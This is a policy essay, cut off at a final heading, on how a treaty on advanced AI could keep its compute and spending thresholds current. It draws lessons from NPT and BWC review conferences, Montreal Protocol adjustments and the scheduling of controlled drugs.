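A treaty could avoid counting FLOP by placing duties on any organisation that spends more than a set amount on AI research, say $1 billion a year. The duties would apply to everything the organisation did, including developing better algorithms and post-training small models, and would take effect before a training run began. OpenAI would have stayed covered when it moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 probably took less computation to train.

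A spending threshold would also go out of date slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, it would need to rise by about 16% over five years. A review conference could make that change, or the threshold could be tied to a simple price index. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing brings more small developers above a fixed compute threshold without making any model above it more dangerous. Cheaper computing would not bring them above a spending threshold.

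But spending is a poor measure of danger once other people can copy or adapt the result. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and expect that developers will have openly released many of them. The draft allows at most 10^23 operations for modifying an existing model. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, could perform that many in roughly ten weeks at full speed, and a group with this equipment would fall far below any plausible spending threshold.

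Spending is also harder for foreign inspectors to observe than a building full of chips. Governments could divide a project among several companies or hide it in a military budget, and the same sum pays for more researchers in some countries than in others. Accountants would need a common definition of AI research, including a rule for chips that a company uses both for experiments and to serve customers. Company-based coverage suits reporting and audits better than a ban, because it doesn't specify which models a developer must not train.

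### What wording can save

Good wording could keep the treaty's purpose current for decades, and a well-worded spending threshold could need little adjustment except for inflation. But the compute ceiling, the approved methods and the tests, which inspectors use to make daily decisions, would still need almost as much revision.

Broad wording would do more to limit the damage from a late revision than to remove the need for revisions. Under the chemical treaty, a state cannot defend a new poison by pointing out that the schedules omit it. The draft AI treaty is less firm. Article I forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and a government could read those words as permitting anything that the later articles leave out. The drafters could remove that defence by stating, as the chemical treaty does of its schedules, that the limits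 exist for verification. Inspectors would still need a lower limit before they could stop a dangerous run that was under the old one.

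## What have five-yearly review conferences been able to update?

Somebody has to decide on that lower limit in time. In the older weapons treaties, the regular occasion for such decisions is the review conference. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most of its 191 parties from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its Article VIII(3) called for a conference after five years to check that the parties were carrying out the treaty's purposes. A majority of the parties could then request further conferences at five-year intervals, and in 1995 the parties made the five-yearly conferences permanent.

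Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) provides for only one review conference, and the parties have scheduled the later ones. The article also requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reaffirms this duty.

A conference can agree on what the existing words of a treaty mean, but neither article lets it rewrite them. Amendments need a separate procedure with ratification, and the parties have never amended either text.

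Such a subsequent agreement gets its legal weight from Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that codifies how states make and interpret treaties. It does not need to be ratified. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, concluded in 2018 that a decision of a conference of parties can qualify, even if adopted by consensus without a vote, to the extent that it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. A vague sentence that governments accept only because each reads it differently does not express such agreement.

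The International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on Japan's whaling programme shows why consensus matters when parties interpret a treaty. Australia, which brought the case, relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. The court refused to treat many of them as subsequent agreements on the whaling convention's interpretation because they had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. A review conference that voted on interpretations would decide faster, but it could not use a subsequent agreement to settle the treaty's meaning for the states it outvoted.

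### What the biological treaty's conferences achieved

The BWC's parties have used their conferences mainly to confirm that new techniques fall under Article I, the broad ban on biological weapons. In 1986 they agreed that it covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones. By 1996 they were worried about genetic engineering and genome research, and recorded that the undertaking in Article I "applies to all such developments".

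The 1996 sentence made it hard for a government caught engineering a new pathogen to argue in its defence that the negotiators of 1972 had never considered its methods. But it did not specify what laboratories had to stop doing, or give anyone the right to inspect them. The definition probably covered these techniques already, which is one reason the parties found it easy to agree.

The same conference was bolder about the use of biological weapons, which Article I does not mention because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited their use in war. Iran proposed an amendment to add it. The other parties preferred a shared understanding that any non-peaceful use effectively violates Article I, which gave them most of the benefit of an amendment without waiting for ratifications.

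Conferences have also created reporting duties. In 1986 the BWC's parties agreed to exchange information every year on subjects including high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They extended the exchange in 1991 and last revised the forms in 2011. The duty is politically but not legally binding, and many governments don't file reports. The Working Group's draft would have the parties review the forms once every five-year cycle, which is the BWC's closest equivalent to updating a reporting threshold.

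These successes had an advantage that a compute threshold would lack: the parties were reading general words generously. A number leaves no such room.

Even this modest work has stalled at times. The 2001 conference broke down over a proposed verification protocol, and the parties suspended it for a year. The 2016 conference could not agree on a programme of work for the following years. It passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted a programme in 2017, according to Richard Guthrie's report from the Geneva negotiations, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

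### The nuclear record

The NPT's parties have held eleven conferences. The table counts as successes only those that agreed on a substantive review of the treaty.

| Year | Agreed review? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The parties adopted a final declaration |
| 1980 | No | They split over disarmament, including a nuclear test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The document set out both positions on the test ban |
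| 1990 | No | The test ban divided them again |
| 1995 | No | They agreed no review, but extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted principles for disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | They agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | They spent much of the conference disputing the agenda |
| 2010 | Yes | They adopted a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
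| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

The successes did not always last. By 2005 the United States no longer accepted some of the thirteen steps agreed in 2000, which was one reason that year's review conference failed. The 2010 plan called for a conference on the Middle East in 2012, but it never took place, and states argued about the issue again in 2015.

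The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without agreeing on an outcome document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, counted four versions of the document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). An early draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and to reducing the risks that emerging technologies create for them, such as interference with command systems. The final draft dropped both references but kept a milder passage about discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies.

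Participants disagree about who caused the failure. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet told journalists no state had blocked consensus; he had seen that there was none and had not put the document forward. But he called one paragraph, which declared that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", a very important reason for the impasse. The American representative said that his government had been ready to join the final draft and that Iran had held the members hostage. Iran's representative accused the United States and Israel, the two nuclear-armed states that had attacked his country, of misusing the conference to distort reality. Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Arms Control Today blamed both sides. They said the Americans insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal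 of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. Russia's delegate blamed a large group of delegations that had come to settle political scores.

An agreement on Iran might not have been enough. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the final day, reports that the late deletions had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to other disputes that could easily have surfaced, such as one over Russia's push to delete text on North Korea.

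In the last hours, the United States proposed moving seven less contentious paragraphs, on improving the review process, into a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it, and China objected that nobody could pick one part out of a package. Chatham House attributes the proposal to Viet instead, and reports that Iran also opposed it. The parties had also turned down a proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold the next conference in 2030, so it will meet in 2031.

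Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. But when delegates negotiate one document and adopt it by consensus, a government with a grievance can block all of it, including technical text it accepts. A review conference for an AI treaty would include many of the same governments.

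### How long an update would wait

This record can be used to estimate how long a needed change would wait for agreement. If the parties meet every T years and the need for a change arises at a random moment, the next conference is T/2 years away on average. If every conference has the same independent chance p of reaching agreement, an average of (1 − p)/p conferences will fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds T years. The average wait is therefore T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

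Four of the eleven NPT review conferences have succeeded. At that rate, with a conference every five years, the average wait for a successful one is about 11 years. That is 2.5 years until the next conference, plus 8.75 years for the failures expected before a success. The 1995 conference is hard to classify. It failed to review how the treaty was working, which is the task that matters here, but it took some of the most important decisions in the treaty's history. Counting it as a success shortens the wait to 8.5 years.

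| Years between meetings | Chance of agreement | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4/11 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 5/11 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 9/10 | 3.1 |
| 5 | Certain | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4/11 | 2.3 |

These assumptions are crude. Governments fought over disarmament and wars at these conferences, and might agree more readily on a narrow technical change. But a conference can also adopt a document that leaves out the change somebody needed. The conferences are not really independent either, since the same disputes return. Three failures in a row do not prove that the process has got worse, because with a constant 4/11 chance of success, any three consecutive conferences would all fail about a quarter of the time. Some waits are also longer than the average. A government that wanted an agreed update just after the 2010 conference will have waited 21 years by the next opportunity.

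The last two rows of the table matter most for an AI treaty. Even if every five-yearly conference succeeded, the average wait for an update would be two and a half years. At the low estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold in that time, so better diplomacy could not make five-yearly conferences fast enough for a compute threshold. Annual meetings with the NPT's poor success rate would be slightly faster than five-yearly conferences that never failed. That comparison overstates the speed of annual meetings, because a dispute that blocks agreement one year will often block it the next.

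### The biological treaty's search for scientific advice

The BWC's parties have been trying to get scientific advice between conferences. In 2022 they set up a working group that is open to all of them and decides by consensus, and asked it, among other things, to recommend a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The group began work in 2023, with 15 days of substantive meetings a year, and was asked to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

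Its draft of October 2025 has two tiers. Every party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, so every state would have a place in the process. The group would survey the chosen topics each year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent experts, meant to be compact enough to write something useful, would use that survey to write a report with findings and recommendations for the governments. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow questions.

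The mechanism would have little power. It could only advise, and the five-yearly conference would choose its broad themes and have to renew its mandate. The draft budget covers four days of meetings a year for the larger body and six for the smaller. A temporary group could start only if no government objected in writing within a set period, so a single government could block an urgent study.

Governments have argued at length over whether the experts must agree among themselves. The October draft requires both bodies to adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". An expert who disagreed could have the objection printed but might still block the report. At the February 2026 session, some delegations wanted consensus reports, though many of these accepted that a report could set out conflicting opinions. Others, including the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada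 Meyer of Brazil, distinguished scientific findings from political decisions. Some delegates also worried that consensus gives every state a veto. Whether reports require consensus would matter to any body that judged AI systems. If 24 experts thought a model could help a novice make a pathogen and one did not, governments would learn more from a report of that split than from a sentence all 25 could accept.

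By August the chair had set the question aside so that other work could continue. It came up again on the last afternoon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, Germany wanted to put the words "by consensus" in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Russia considered the whole paragraph tied to the principle of consensus and asked to return to the earlier version, which the group kept.

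Governments also disagree about whether the parties' annual meeting should be able to take decisions to keep the treaty up to date, or whether only the five-yearly conference should have that power. CBW Events reports that delegates asked what would happen if a conference failed to complete a task, such as appointing the committee's members. The mechanism might then not operate for five years.

Bargaining over international assistance has also slowed the work. The parties are negotiating a mechanism for assistance alongside the scientific one, and some delegates insist on equal prominence for the two. Progress on scientific advice has therefore depended partly on disputes over sanctions, export licences and who may contribute to a fund. A proposal in December 2024 would have let a special conference adopt both mechanisms without waiting for 2027. Russia blocked it, relying on a reading of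 the group's mandate that most parties did not share, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

Drafting has moved faster since. CBW Events (2025) reported that about half of the text was agreed by December 2025. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) put the share at 93.5 per cent by the end of August 2026, including passages settled only in informal talks. This figure is a poor measure of how close the parties are to a deal, because the remaining passages include the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. Every agreed paragraph is also provisional, and governments may abandon it if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without agreement.

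The group has five working days left. Its last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* (2026), and the annual meeting of the parties is due to follow on 14 to 16 December. If the group succeeds, its report goes to the 2027 review conference, which must still decide to create the mechanism. If it does, the treaty would have an advisory committee about five years after the parties asked for a proposal. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to recent reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature.

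### What review conferences are good for

The best argument for review conferences is that every party may take part. Experts may know more about a technology, but they do not live with the consequences in every country. When the BWC's working group discussed who should sit on the expert committee, Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if people met to discuss matters that affected his country, which has frequent disease outbreaks, without Uganda being represented. Governments that helped to write a rule may also be more willing to defend it at home and pay for it.

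States participate less equally than the rules suggest. Arms Control Today counted diplomats from 130 states at the 2026 NPT conference, about two-thirds of the parties. At the BWC talks in August, some small delegations told CBW Events that they could not follow several parallel groups because they often had only one person available. Delegations also lose experienced people. Researchers and organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works before the 2022 conference, but by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part. A permanent staff would at least retain what it had learned.

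Defenders can also point out that treaties survive failed reviews. After the May failure, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the NPT's legal obligations remained. Chatham House notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Elbahtimy argues that failed reviews still do harm. He thinks a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' continued investment in it, and that repeated failure erodes both.

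Even if the NPT has lost little so far from failed review conferences, an AI treaty could not count on withstanding them as well. The NPT's central bans contain no figure that better technology makes obsolete, and nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check compliance, have their own institutions, so inspectors can keep working even when conferences fail for years. If an AI treaty relied on a conference to update its compute threshold, each failure would leave inspectors applying a limit that no longer covered dangerous models.

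In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models when scheduled renegotiation helps. Governments that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided may refuse a permanent commitment yet accept a temporary one, which they can renegotiate after seeing how it works. A temporary commitment becomes more attractive as the uncertainty grows, and less attractive when renegotiation is expensive or when other events make it hard to tell what the agreement itself has done. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found in a random sample of treaties that states facing more uncertainty do tend to limit how long their agreements last.

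Her argument fits the larger bargain in an AI treaty. Governments cannot know at the start whether a ceiling on training will slow their growth much or favour countries that already have strong models. A review after five years would let them sign without accepting those risks permanently. Her argument fits the ceiling's numerical value much less well, because the parties would have to correct it repeatedly. The burden of each renegotiation would be a reason not to use a conference for this.

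Koremenos's main case was the NPT. Some non-nuclear states had resisted a permanent treaty in the 1960s, so the negotiators gave it an initial life of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that period to decide, by a majority of the parties, how long to extend the treaty. At the 1995 conference, unlike at the other ten, a handful of opponents therefore could not prevent a decision, and leaving without one would have put the treaty's future in doubt. Once it was clear that a majority wanted an indefinite extension, the conference adopted it without a vote. It still could not agree on a review of the treaty, for which it needed consensus.

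## How does the Montreal Protocol change its controls without a new treaty?

A majority of the NPT's parties was enough to settle that treaty's future in 1995. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, who meet every year, have a similar power to change their treaty's figures. The 1987 treaty has 198 parties and limits how much each country may produce and consume of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone protecting life from ultraviolet light. These include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties, have more time to comply.

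The parties can change the limit on a listed chemical by a decision called an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification. To control a chemical that is not on the list, they have to amend the treaty.

### Who assesses and who decides

*Article 6*, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. One panel studies the ozone layer, and a second studies how its loss affects people and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines whether industry could manage without a chemical and at what cost. The panels have completed nine full assessments since 1991 and will finish a tenth at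 the end of 2026, according to the Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026).

Governments, not the panels, set the limits at the annual Meeting of the Parties, and they decide which questions each assessment must cover. Because assessments come every four years and the industry changes quickly, the panels also send progress reports every year, and the technology panel takes on special requests.

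The technology panel has 19 members and relies on five specialist committees of 14 to 38 members each, which cover subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. The experts volunteer their time, and they hold some of their meetings on company premises. In 2025 Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling components, and Midea, a Chinese manufacturer of air conditioners, hosted the refrigeration committee free of charge. The year before, the foams committee met at an association of companies that make raw materials for foam.

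The panel needs such people because engineers who build cooling equipment know best whether a substitute works in it. But they may also have reasons to exaggerate how hard a change would be or to favour their employers' products. The main protection against this is that the panel can only advise. Nine of its 19 members come from developing countries. It is also the only one of the three panels for which the parties have set standing terms of reference, which govern its membership and working procedures.

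Governments still worry about bias. At the November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest in the task force that estimates how much money developing countries need. The parties told the panel to use a clearly explained method for that estimate and to show its calculations in an appendix. They postponed a decision on how to organise the panel. Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid in an AI body, because few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model.

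The arrangement is cheap. In 2025, panel meetings and travel for experts from developing countries cost about $340,000, roughly 6% of the treaty trust fund's spending.

### An adjustment, step by step

Paragraph 9 of the current Article 2 sets out the procedure. The Secretariat sends a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

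If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, a proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. The developing countries have more than two-thirds of the votes, but they could not impose a cut on the developed countries without some of their votes.

The United Nations Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then notifies every party. The adjustment takes effect six months after the notice unless the decision sets another date. It binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and the paragraph gives them no right to opt out. However, a US court has declined to enforce a different kind of decision by the parties, on exemptions.

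The same procedure covers the factors used to count chemicals. The treaty weights each tonne by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone the chemical destroys compared with a standard CFC. In 1995 the parties lowered the factor for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. At the same meeting they cut a percentage used to set the ceiling on another group of chemicals from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties relating to controlled substances*. For an AI treaty, the nearest equivalents would be a new rule for counting FLOP and a new ceiling.

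The voting rule used to favour large consumers more. Under the 1987 version of *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change, much as the big shipping nations can under SOLAS. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with the two separate majorities, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). This gave developing countries a collective veto. The amendment also created a fund to pay their costs.

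The 1987 negotiators also set a default that would suit a compute ceiling. They scheduled a freeze on the main CFCs, then a cut of 20% from July 1993 and of 50% from July 1998. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so deadlock would have tightened the controls. A timetable written in advance for AI would soon be wrong, but the parties could correct it by adjustment, and the ceiling would at least keep falling while they argued.

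The Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Its index of decisions also includes one from an extraordinary meeting on methyl bromide, but that one is not among the adopted adjustments. The parties used the power often in the first decade and rarely afterwards, although they could have used it every year.

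The parties to the Protocol seem to have adopted adjustments without voting. SilverLining's *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)*, an article by an advocacy group, says that the Protocol operates by unanimous consensus, and the Secretariat's list shows no sign of a vote on any adjustment. This doesn't prove that there was never a vote, and the option of a vote can matter even if nobody uses it. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain for better terms, whereas at an NPT review conference it can refuse to agree.

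### Why a new substance takes longer

Four meetings in the 1990s each adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the two procedures can be compared directly. The table covers the first three meetings. The dates for adjustments come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and a United Nations notice. The figures for amendments come from a report prepared for the European Commission, *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances as Controlled Substances* (2003).

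| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | Share of parties bound by the amendment in February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 | 89% |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 | 78% |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | November 1999 | 49% |

The adjustments took eight to ten months to bind every party. The amendments took 19 to 26 months to take effect, and then only for the states that had ratified them, although the parties had lowered the number of ratifications required from two-thirds of the membership to 20 states. The 1999 meeting in Beijing adopted an amendment that added a single chemical, bromochloromethane, and more than three years later only 46 of the 184 parties had accepted it.

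The delay starts before the parties vote. The scientific panel fixed the scope of its 1998 assessment in December 1995, so a chemical identified just after that could have waited seven years, until the next assessment, to be covered. The parties could have asked for a special study at any time, but according to the report for the Commission, they had provided no money for one.

Manufacturers can use the delay in controlling a chemical to build a market for it. In April 1997 one of the technology panel's committees asked the parties to consider the solvent n-propyl bromide urgently. Nearly six years later the parties had not begun to add it to the list, and sales had grown. They had also left out halon-1202, although its estimated ozone-depleting potential was higher than that of 72 of the 96 chemicals on the list.

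Under the 1987 text, a decision to add a substance would become effective once two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it, although the text also referred to the ordinary amendment procedure, which requires ratification. The London Amendment deleted the two-thirds sentence. In November 2004 the European Commission asked for authority to negotiate a faster procedure, according to EU Monitor's *Recommendation from the Commission to the Council for the European Community* (2004), but the current text still requires an amendment to add a substance.

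The 2003 report argued that a faster procedure would not have been unusual. Eight of the other environmental treaties it examined let parties add items to a control list by a decision that binds every state that does not opt out. On average, fewer than one state opted out of each change. The report acknowledged that adding an item to those lists may have been easier for governments than giving up an industrial chemical.

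The Protocol uses trade restrictions to encourage ratification. Parties must ban imports of controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Since 1990, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as outside the treaty for that chemical, even if it is a party. By November 2025, 197 parties had ratified every amendment except the newest.

The newest amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed adding them in 2009. The parties agreed to the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019). It entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 169 parties had ratified it by November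 2025.

Ratification of the Kigali Amendment took little more than two of the nearly ten years between the first proposals and entry into force. The parties needed the other seven to agree on using an ozone treaty to protect the climate, and a quicker legal procedure could not have shortened that. The equivalent for an AI treaty would be changing its purpose as well as the list of what it controls.

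The Protocol now weights HFCs by their global warming potential. The parties had to amend the treaty to add HFCs, but they can revise the weights by adjustment, which does not require ratification.

### Two adjustments to the same chemicals

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier replacement for CFCs, do less damage to ozone but still do some. The parties brought HCFCs under the protocol's controls in 1992 and decided in 2007 to phase them out faster.

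The panels had carried out their regular assessment for 2006 and expected to publish it early in 2007, according to UNEP's archived page *Assessment Panels*. The parties met in Montreal that September, and UNEP's agenda for the meeting included both the panels' combined report and a proposal on HCFCs. They adopted the adjustment on 21 September, according to InforMEA's *Decision XIX/6* (2007). The adjustment is based on the Article 6 assessments, according to its legal text in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007). It became law in 2008 under the usual six-month rule.

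UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* gives the new schedule:

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Already under control | 2013, at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| First cut | 75% by 2010 | 10% by 2015 |
| Second cut | 90% by 2015 | 35% by 2020 |
| Third cut | | 67.5% by 2025 |
| Phase-out | 2020 | 2030 |
| Allowance for servicing | 0.5% until 2030 | Average of 2.5% a year until 2040 |

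The previous deadline for developing countries was 2040. In return for the earlier date, the parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund, created in London, would have stable and sufficient money to meet all agreed extra costs. Experts had made the case for a change in their reports, but governments still had to negotiate who would pay for it. The governments also chose a baseline two years in the future, which may have given some countries a reason to use more HCFCs in 2009 and 2010. An AI treaty that based each country's quota on its future computing capacity would create the same incentive.

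The decision included dates for reviewing the exceptions, and one review led the parties to loosen the controls. In 2018 the technology panel reported that developed countries would still need small amounts of HCFCs after 2020 for laboratory work, fire protection and some niche uses, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*. On 9 November the parties therefore permitted their use for servicing existing fire equipment, as solvents in making rocket engines and in aerosols for treating burns. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the depositary sent its notice on 21 December and the change took effect on 21 June 2019, about six months before the phase-out date.

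In July 2025 delegates reviewed the 2.5% allowance for developing countries, agreed to keep it and concluded that they did not need a formal decision.

### Would the same procedure work for AI?

The Protocol had several advantages that an AI treaty would only partly share. One was that a country could give up CFCs and still keep its food cold. Substitutes were not obvious or cheap in 1987, but companies developed them, and each new generation made it easier to tighten the controls on the previous one. A training ceiling, however, would take away the capability itself. A hospital might manage with a narrow medical model, but a government that wants the strongest general model for its armed forces would have no safe substitute.

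A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with few developers able to afford the largest training runs and few companies making the chips. But a tonne of CFCs destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, while algorithmic progress keeps increasing the number of developers that need monitoring under an AI treaty.

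Money would help persuade some governments. The Multilateral Fund's latest replenishment, in 2023, was just under $1 billion, the largest so far. A similar fund could pay for poorer countries to use approved models if they accepted limits on training their own. It would do little to persuade the United States and China, which would give up the most under a ceiling and would probably have to supply much of the money.

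Governments also knew that the ozone controls would generally tighten. The Protocol's preamble makes the elimination of ozone-depleting substances its ultimate objective, so most adjustments only settled how soon that would happen. Governments can more easily accept binding changes without a right to opt out if the changes will nearly always go in a direction they have already agreed to. A compute ceiling would also usually move down, but parties that trusted new safety methods would press to raise it, and a reporting threshold may need to rise.

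Scientists can check compliance with the ozone controls without anyone's permission by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2025 the panels reported that emissions of one gas, HFC-23, were 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes higher than countries' reports and other estimates could explain, though they could not identify the source. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so an AI panel would depend much more on what governments and companies chose to disclose.

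Even with these advantages, the procedure would be slow for a compute threshold. If meetings are a year apart and proposals need six months' notice, the average delay between a need arising at a random time and a meeting that can act on it is 12 months. Entry into force takes about eight months more. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall about sixfold in those 20 months. That is much less than the 16-fold fall during the average wait for a five-yearly conference, even if no conference fails. The parties could reduce the delay further by shortening the notice period or choosing an earlier date in the decision, as the Protocol allows.

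The ozone parties may start meeting less often. In July 2026 the Secretariat set out options for saving money, one of which was to meet every two years and cut the panels' regular progress reports to one every four years. With meetings two years apart, the average delay would rise to about 26 months, and the fall in required computation over that period would rise to about elevenfold. That delay may be acceptable for the ozone treaty, whose main schedules already run for decades.

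An adjustment would suit tightening the limit on training computation from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, because the treaty would already cover training computation. Adding inference or a capability test would be more like adding a new substance. The treaty would then control different companies and countries, inspectors would need different access, and governments could reasonably say that they had never agreed to the new controls. The parties could avoid some later amendments by listing several metrics in the original treaty and leaving their values to adjustment, but they would have to identify the right metrics before signing.

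## How do WHO experts and a UN commission update the lists of controlled drugs?

The international drug conventions let governments bring a new substance under control without amending the treaty, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot do. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) covers opium, heroin, cocaine and cannabis, among others. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and many sedatives. Each convention has four lists, called schedules, and a drug's schedule determines how strictly states must control it.

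The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, an independent group that advises the World Health Organization (WHO), reviews the evidence on a substance. WHO then sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the Commission votes. Its decision binds all the parties, though most of them have no seat. Representatives of 134 states attended the March 2026 session, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), so well over half of the governments there could not vote.

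### Who decides what

A government or WHO starts the procedure by notifying the UN Secretary-General. Under the 1961 convention, WHO's experts ask whether people are likely to abuse the substance as they do drugs already on the lists, with similar ill effects, or whether someone could convert it into one of those drugs. The UN commission can then accept or refuse WHO's recommendation. It cannot make a change that WHO has not recommended, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains.

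The 1971 convention gives governments more freedom and makes the experts' authority more explicit. WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so governments are not supposed to vote on whether a drug causes dependence. But governments may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), the Commission can accept the recommendation, put the drug in a different schedule or reject control altogether.

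| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | A simple majority of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Date of effect | The day a party receives notice of the decision | 180 days after the notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |
| Appeal to the Economic and Social Council | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |

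The majority required under the 1971 Convention is a share of all the Commission's members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 18 governments can block a listing. Fourteen European Union countries were members of the Commission in March 2026, and they normally vote together.

A government that opts out under the 1971 convention escapes only some of its duties. It must explain in writing why its circumstances are exceptional. Even for a drug in the strictest schedule, it must require licences and prescriptions, control imports and exports, report statistics and punish violations. If the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance, believes that the opt-out seriously endangers the treaty's aims, it can demand an explanation and may eventually recommend that other parties stop trading particular drugs with the country.

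Under SOLAS, by contrast, a government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it. An AI treaty could copy the drug rule by letting a state reject a lower training ceiling while still requiring it to license and report every run above that ceiling. Inspectors would then at least know about the runs that the other parties had banned.

An appeal to the Council does not suspend the Commission's decision. The Council may confirm, alter or reverse the decision. Like the Commission, the Council is made up of governments, and neither convention provides for a second scientific opinion from outside WHO.

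### From first detection to binding control

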